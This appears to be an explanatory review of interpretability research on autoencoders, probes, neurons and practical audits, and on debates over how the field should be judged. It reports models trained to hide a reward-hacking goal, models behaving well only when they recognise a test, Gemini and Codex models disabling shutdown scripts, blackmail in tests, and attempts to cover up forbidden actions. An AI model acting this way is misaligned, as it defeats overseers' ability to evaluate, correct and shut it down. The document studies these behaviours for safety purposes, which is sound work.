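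In the tests of probing and steering, researchers knew which concept they wanted. Google DeepMind later judged that autoencoders are powerful for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study would do better to build a dataset for it. The discoveries it cites include units that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing, and signs that a model plans ahead. In one case, researchers at Anthropic found that when Claude Haiku 3.5 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line.

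Autoencoders have also revealed faults in data. When Smith and colleagues looked at the units that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one unit seemed to respond to question marks. They then realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Correcting the data before training probably helped the linear probes too, so the comparison understates what the autoencoder contributed.

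It is less certain that the discovery required an autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues found an autoencoder unit that distinguished text by ChatGPT from text by people, but it mostly responded to punctuation. It could tell them apart because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later applied an ordinary logistic regression probe to 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The autoencoder was convenient because its units already had labels, but the simpler probe led to the same discovery.

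In another dataset, of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the output of a single autoencoder unit differed from many of the labels. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the label for 25% of them. Logistic regression had also pointed to mislabelled sentences, but the autoencoder unit was considerably more accurate on the sentences with wrong labels. This is one of the few comparisons in the study in which an autoencoder clearly did better.

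### Audits of planted goals

A stricter test of discovery is to train a model to pursue a hidden goal and see whether people can find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three of them discovered its goal. Their methods included autoencoders, questioning the model and searching its training data.

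This is close to an application-grounded evaluation, because the auditors were specialists doing a shortened version of a real job with a known answer. But when a team has several tools, we can't tell how much each one contributed. Bricken and colleagues later gave the job to AI agents, whose tools researchers can add or remove. The agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained on data without those documents.

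The difference suggests that the autoencoder may have served mainly as a way to search the training data. That would still be useful to a company auditing its own model. It would help less if the hidden goal did not appear in any document, or if an outside auditor had no access to the data.

### When a model recognises a test

The best-known practical success involved Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model before release and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers damped the internal activity associated with recognising a test and reran the tests, the measured rate rose to about 8%.

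The result gave the developer information about a model it was about to release that none of the reconstruction scores could have provided. The true rate could still be higher or lower than 8%. The damping was only partial, so the rate might have been higher without any recognition at all. But changing a model's activations can have side effects, which could have caused some of the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind describes ruling this out as a core difficulty of such work. One check is to make equally large changes in unrelated directions and see whether behaviour gets worse by the same amount.

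The most effective method, which again was not an autoencoder, used the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. This closely resembles the "difference in means" baseline in *AxBench*. The researchers already suspected what they were looking for, so they did not need a method that could discover it.

### Explanations in ordinary language

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, replace the list of units with a few paragraphs of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations for one token and writes a description of them. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activations from that description alone.

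Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on summaries, written by another model, of the text that produced the activations. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that the reconstructor can turn back into accurate activations. A further penalty discourages it from drifting too far from normal language. The main score is the fraction of variance explained:

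FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activations)

The initial training on summaries gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

As with the older autoencoders, this score measures reconstruction, not whether the description is true. A verbaliser could score well by using a code that only the reconstructor can decode. The researchers tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

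The descriptions also became more informative during training, in tests where the researchers knew something that the activations should contain. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification test with Claude Opus 4.6. In another experiment, the researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to "mouse" and its related words throughout a description, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations. The model changed the rhyme in its poem to match about half the time, which is evidence that the description had captured something the model used.

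But the descriptions often contained false statements about the text the model was reading, and the rate of false statements stayed about the same as the reconstruction score improved. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

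The researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about what the model is planning or suspects in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it could draw its own inferences and describe something "not actually present" in the activations. A linear probe is too simple to do this. They therefore recommend using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, then testing those by other means.

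### What the descriptions revealed in audits

This approach worked well when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that, well before it began its reply, the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. They found such examples, so they could confirm the cause without relying on the descriptions.

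They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the description of any token referred to a test. By this measure, the model recognised a test in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, it never mentioned in its written output that it might be in a test. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

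The measure rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal signal that it was being tested, and fell when they weakened it. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. These results support using the measure to compare evaluations, but the percentages mean little on their own because they depend on the choice of 50 tokens. In a test involving blackmail, the method also detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

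Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the planted goal. They gave an AI agent different combinations of tools and asked it to find the root cause of the model's behaviour. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. Ordinary sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any combination. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

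A simple baseline did well here too. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, they often found the answer almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder therefore helped most when an auditor could examine the model's internals but not its training data. It did little to help agents find more of the model's individual habits.

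The test may have been easier to pass because the researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer where earlier work on the same model had already found a representation of reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned specific biases but not the reward models behind them. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read, and reading several takes a lot of compute. For a mid-sized open model, the reinforcement learning for a single layer took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

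## Should interpretability research be judged by practical tasks?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoders to reconstruct activations, but much of their case for using the autoencoders came from audits. Researchers disagree about how much practical tasks should guide the field. Some want to use them to decide which projects to start and which to drop. Others would use them only to check a finding at the end, and still others would aim for a complete understanding of neural networks and leave applications for later.

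In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for judging interpretability research by practical tasks in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They explained why their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. They claimed that one more researcher would probably achieve more by working on tasks related to safety, though they didn't ask everyone else to stop pursuing complete reverse-engineering.

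### From a distant goal to a task

The Google DeepMind team wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, to go well. Nobody can run an experiment on that, so the team recommends choosing an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, and then a proxy task. The proxy task stands in for that goal and has a result that researchers can check on today's models.

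One project the team supervised began with the broad goal of controlling what models learn from further training. Sometimes the training data contain a spurious correlation that nobody can realistically remove. For example, a highly capable model might notice hints that it is in training. The stepping-stone goal was to control what a model learns despite such a correlation. For the proxy task, the researchers used data in which every example contained a misleading cue. They tried to stop the model from learning the cue, and they were not allowed to change the data. SPIRE's repair would have broken this rule because it added altered photographs. After several failures, the researchers found they could switch off the parts of the model's activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept.

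A proxy task resembles Chen and colleagues' target use case but is a less direct test. The hospital can test a heat map on its own staff and classifier, but the team's goals concern future models, so a method that succeeds on a proxy task may still fail on the models it is meant for. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current ones, at least if they arrive soon, and points out that almost all experimental safety research depends on a similar assumption.

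The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years. But it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress is usually made in shorter steps.

A proxy task can test a prediction about the model instead of being an application. Someone who thinks they understand part of a model can predict what changing that part will do, then make the change. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests. The team asks researchers to test predictions about behaviour because a claim that some unit "represents" awareness of tests is easy to make but hard to check.

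### What does success on a task establish?

Google DeepMind warns that researchers who optimise a proxy task too hard will fit its quirks instead of solving the underlying problem. Its example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would score perfectly on a test made up of such cases but miss strategic deception.

How much a good result should change a researcher's mind depends on how easily a useless method could have produced it:

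odds after the test = odds before × P(pass | method works) / P(pass | method doesn't work)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a lie detector works on strategic deception. If the test contains only open admissions, a detector that works and one that just spots admissions might each pass 95% of the time, so the developer learns nothing from a pass. If the test also includes lies without admissions, the detector that just spots admissions might pass only 5% of the time. A working detector would then be 19 times as likely to pass, and a pass would raise the chance that the detector works to 95%.

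Joshi and colleagues, who proposed the checklist for causal claims, similarly argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations. The audits of the model with a planted goal did not fully meet this standard, because auditors could succeed by searching its training data, which Google DeepMind doubts would work on a real hidden goal.

The team advises researchers to keep asking how they could succeed at the task without making progress toward the goal, to test on different data, and to replace a task that no longer measures that progress. If every available task is very poor, the team usually recommends waiting. For instance, it thinks detecting deception in models that reason in numbers instead of words is important, but too little is known about what such models will look like.

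A 2026 essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, raises a different concern, that focusing on task scores leads researchers to neglect understanding. Suppose two methods get the same score, but researchers know why the first works and not the second. The score gives them no reason to prefer the first method, although knowing why it works could help them predict when it will fail.

### Trying the simplest method first

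Google DeepMind wants researchers to begin with the simplest methods that might work and to develop more complicated ones only if those fail. Simple methods include changing the prompt and reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

The team did this when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. While solving a series of maths problems, the model received a message that requesting the next problem would shut it down before it had finished them all, but it could disable the shutdown script. It sometimes did so even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

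This looked like self-preservation, but the chain of thought suggested that the model was confused. It couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritised the problems. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they saw no need to examine its internals. The explanation may not apply to every model, since the research organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

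In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argues that a fuller understanding would make such investigations much easier. Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving a personal opinion, compares simple experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message provides a little information, and together they can be misleading. With a debugger that shows the program's internal state, a programmer may discover several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao expects a fuller understanding to matter most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be secretly working against its developers.

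The shutdown case doesn't settle the argument. The simple method worked because Gemini wrote down its reasoning and the researchers could test their explanation by changing a sentence. A deceptive model could evade this method by writing an innocent account of its behaviour and complying whenever the instructions were strict.

Gao also questions whether methods that work on today's models will keep working. People sometimes fix broken software by changing settings until it runs, without knowing why the fix worked or when it will fail. If researchers understood why a safety method worked, they could better predict which changes to a model might break it. This is a good reason to want understanding, but findings about the internals of today's networks may not carry over to future ones either, as Google DeepMind says of much existing research.

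In a comment on Gao's essay, one reader adds that practical methods may only work up to a point. If developers optimise a model against an interpretability tool, they favour models whose problems the tool fails to detect. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of the problem instead. The reader suggests that such understanding might also be harder for a model to evade.

### Can researchers measure full understanding?

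Gao agrees that researchers need feedback, but thinks they can get it without practical tasks. In one proposed test, researchers would explain when each of a network's features activates, predict the feature's activity from the explanation, and run the network with the predicted activity in place of the real activity. If the explanations are good, the network should perform as well as before. This test is more demanding than the automated interpretability scores on which untrained networks do well, because an untrained network has no performance to preserve.

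In another test, researchers would check whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for some behaviour. An explanation that named only one of the two interchangeable units in Méloux and colleagues' example would fail, because that unit is sufficient but not necessary.

Gao writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest metrics researchers have devised, so researchers have to use weaker metrics for now and move to stricter ones as methods improve. To show progress, Gao compares a well-known circuit from 2022 with more recent work. The 2022 circuit explained a simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head had 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels, and it left out another major part of the network. By late 2025, Gao and colleagues could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity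 with about six channels and neurons.

The comparison is imperfect because Gao and colleagues trained new models designed to have simpler circuits. Gao guesses researchers could extend the techniques to existing models. Even if they can't, Gao hopes that fully understanding a model the size of GPT-1 (OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018) would show researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

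Another reader doubts that anyone could fully understand a large model, because no person could hold that much detail in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would be almost as hard, because it would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidated the answer. Models can also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to establish what the component normally does. If "full understanding" means answers that are more reliable but still uncertain, the reader sees little difference between Gao's programme and the pragmatic one.

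The two sides would still judge a result differently. Gao would count a simpler and more faithful circuit as progress even if nobody could use it yet. Google DeepMind thinks researchers should judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by what it achieves on tasks. By that standard, work on a tiny model could look unproductive for years, whether or not it eventually led to an interpretable large one.

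### Can anyone plan a discovery?

The pragmatic programme allows curiosity-driven research but limits its duration. Researchers choose a setting where they are likely to find something important, explore it for a fixed period, and then look for a task that can test what they found. Google DeepMind aims for two weeks and suggests extending the period no more than once without a task.

One of its examples began by comparing a model trained to reason with the base model it came from. The two mostly made similar predictions, but they differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered its approach. If the researchers supplied "Wait", the base model could continue quite well. They suspected that the base model could already reconsider its approach but couldn't identify when to do so. To test this, they let the base model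 write the text while the reasoning model occasionally signaled it to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. The researchers thought of the task only after exploring, but it could still have shown that their idea was wrong.

Some critics think important discoveries don't fit into such a process. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would produce benefits within ten years. The interpretability researcher David Bau also defends curiosity, arguing that nobody can predict which techniques will be useful.

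Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its researchers disagree about how much of it there should be. But the team argues that researchers already do too much of this work relative to its value because they enjoy it, though it finds it hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering. Newton and Darwin are also a selective sample, since people don't remember the many researchers who followed their curiosity and found nothing.

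Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic has had success with a looser approach. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful during the research. One project started with the vague question of what the "Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern in the activations that seemed to correspond to the Assistant. They could then ask whether strengthening this pattern made the model harder to manipulate without reducing its abilities. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can work with fewer limits because it has good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover.

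Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop it recognising tests so that they could measure how often it would misbehave, which also gave them a reason not to optimise for a result. Several steering patterns stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead to blackmail. If researchers kept trying patterns until one produced blackmail, the rate they reported would partly reflect their search. Leaving the practical task until the end reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because researchers who explore freely may also try many patterns before they find an interesting one.

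### Steinhardt's middle position

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt (2025) agrees with the pragmatists that researchers need checkable tasks, and with Gao that good explanations must reflect how networks build complex calculations from simpler ones. But Steinhardt thinks people may be unable to understand networks completely by studying them directly, and proposes training an AI assistant to gain that understanding for them.

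The assistant would learn a task that requires knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting what will happen when researchers change them. In one version, an encoder turns the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder predicts the model's behaviour from that list alone. The researchers then train the decoder to answer people's questions. A sparse autoencoder also produces a short list, but it is trained to rebuild the activations rather than to predict the model's behaviour.

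A person can read the list, but it might not mean what it appears to mean, because the encoder and decoder could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions for the same risk. Steinhardt suggests also rewarding the assistant when its answers help people, possibly with a language model standing in for the person. Experiments by Chen, Johnson and colleagues give reason for caution about that substitution, since an algorithm often made much better use of an explanation than people did.

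Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, has since expanded this work. Its *Research* page (2026) describes a programme to train "Oversight Foundation Models", which are meant to be better than people at testing other models and answering questions about their behaviour.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team moved towards practical work during 2026. It had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now focuses more on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

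One reason is that developers may become less able to detect problems by reading what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants to improve methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

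This change makes interpretability more urgent, which supports the pragmatists' emphasis on near-term work, but it also weakens one of their favourite simple methods, reading the chain of thought. The researchers who investigated Gemini's resistance to shutdown got their explanation that way. If the model had reasoned without writing, they might have needed to look inside it.

Another reason is that AI systems have begun to cause real incidents. Lindsey mentions attacks on people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced it. These questions are much narrower than how the whole model works, and the answers have a clear use for the developer, who must explain the incident and prevent another.

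The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour in new situations. It is continuing basic research on this and on how models think, so practical tasks are not its only reason to start a project. But it has changed the balance between its long-term aim and work that could help soon.

Some of its basic research could serve both purposes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. The original averages many measurements of how small changes in the activations affect later calculations. Some of these measurements are very noisy, so the new version groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In tests, it revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably. For instance,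 if a model worked out the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, such a tool might reveal "France" even if the model wrote only "Paris". That could help someone monitor unwritten reasoning, although an innocent step whose answer is known is easier to find than one that a model has a reason to hide.

### Are neurons already readable?

While Anthropic was moving away from the goal of full understanding, researchers at the startup Goodfire argued that full understanding might be much closer than people thought. In October, Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay that offers a working hypothesis about neurons, the individual units in a network's layers. Researchers had built sparse autoencoders partly because they thought networks packed several unrelated concepts into each neuron.

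Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata found that 99–100% of them were after later improvements to the network's design, with no change to its size or training data.

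The same issue arises in language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", although the inputs seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

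In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make Goodfire's technical case that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. To test sparsity, they kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. In one language model, keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts they tested raised prediction error by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has roughly 35 times as many neurons. The falling share makes large models look cleaner, whereas someone trying to follow a calculation would have about 20 times as many neurons to keep track of.

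Critics also doubt that having readable neurons means we understand the model. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because researchers can describe each part of a model without knowing how the parts work together. Suppose a model uses 320 neurons in each of its 40 layers for one token, and researchers can correctly say what 99% of those 12,800 neurons are doing. They would still be wrong about 128 neurons, and they might not know how the other 12,672 combine to produce the output.

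The descriptions may also fail in unusual situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) compares Goodfire's results with the reasons researchers gave in 2021 for reverse-engineering language models. Those researchers hoped to explain safety problems, identify new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of future models. All of these involve behaviour that developers didn't expect. Tigges and colleagues mention a neuron for "Colorado" that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. A description based on ordinary text could be right about such a neuron almost all the time and still miss its behaviour in the rare cases that matter.

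*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether readable neurons are useful. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output, without training a new tool or collecting labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. A trained classifier is therefore probably still the better choice for a developer who has good examples, but the neurons could help one who has none.

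Seeing which neurons had changed also helped auditors find hidden behaviour in models that had received further training. Shone and Dunlap examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. A developer about to publish such a model could act on this result, because someone who downloaded the model might be able to recover the knowledge.
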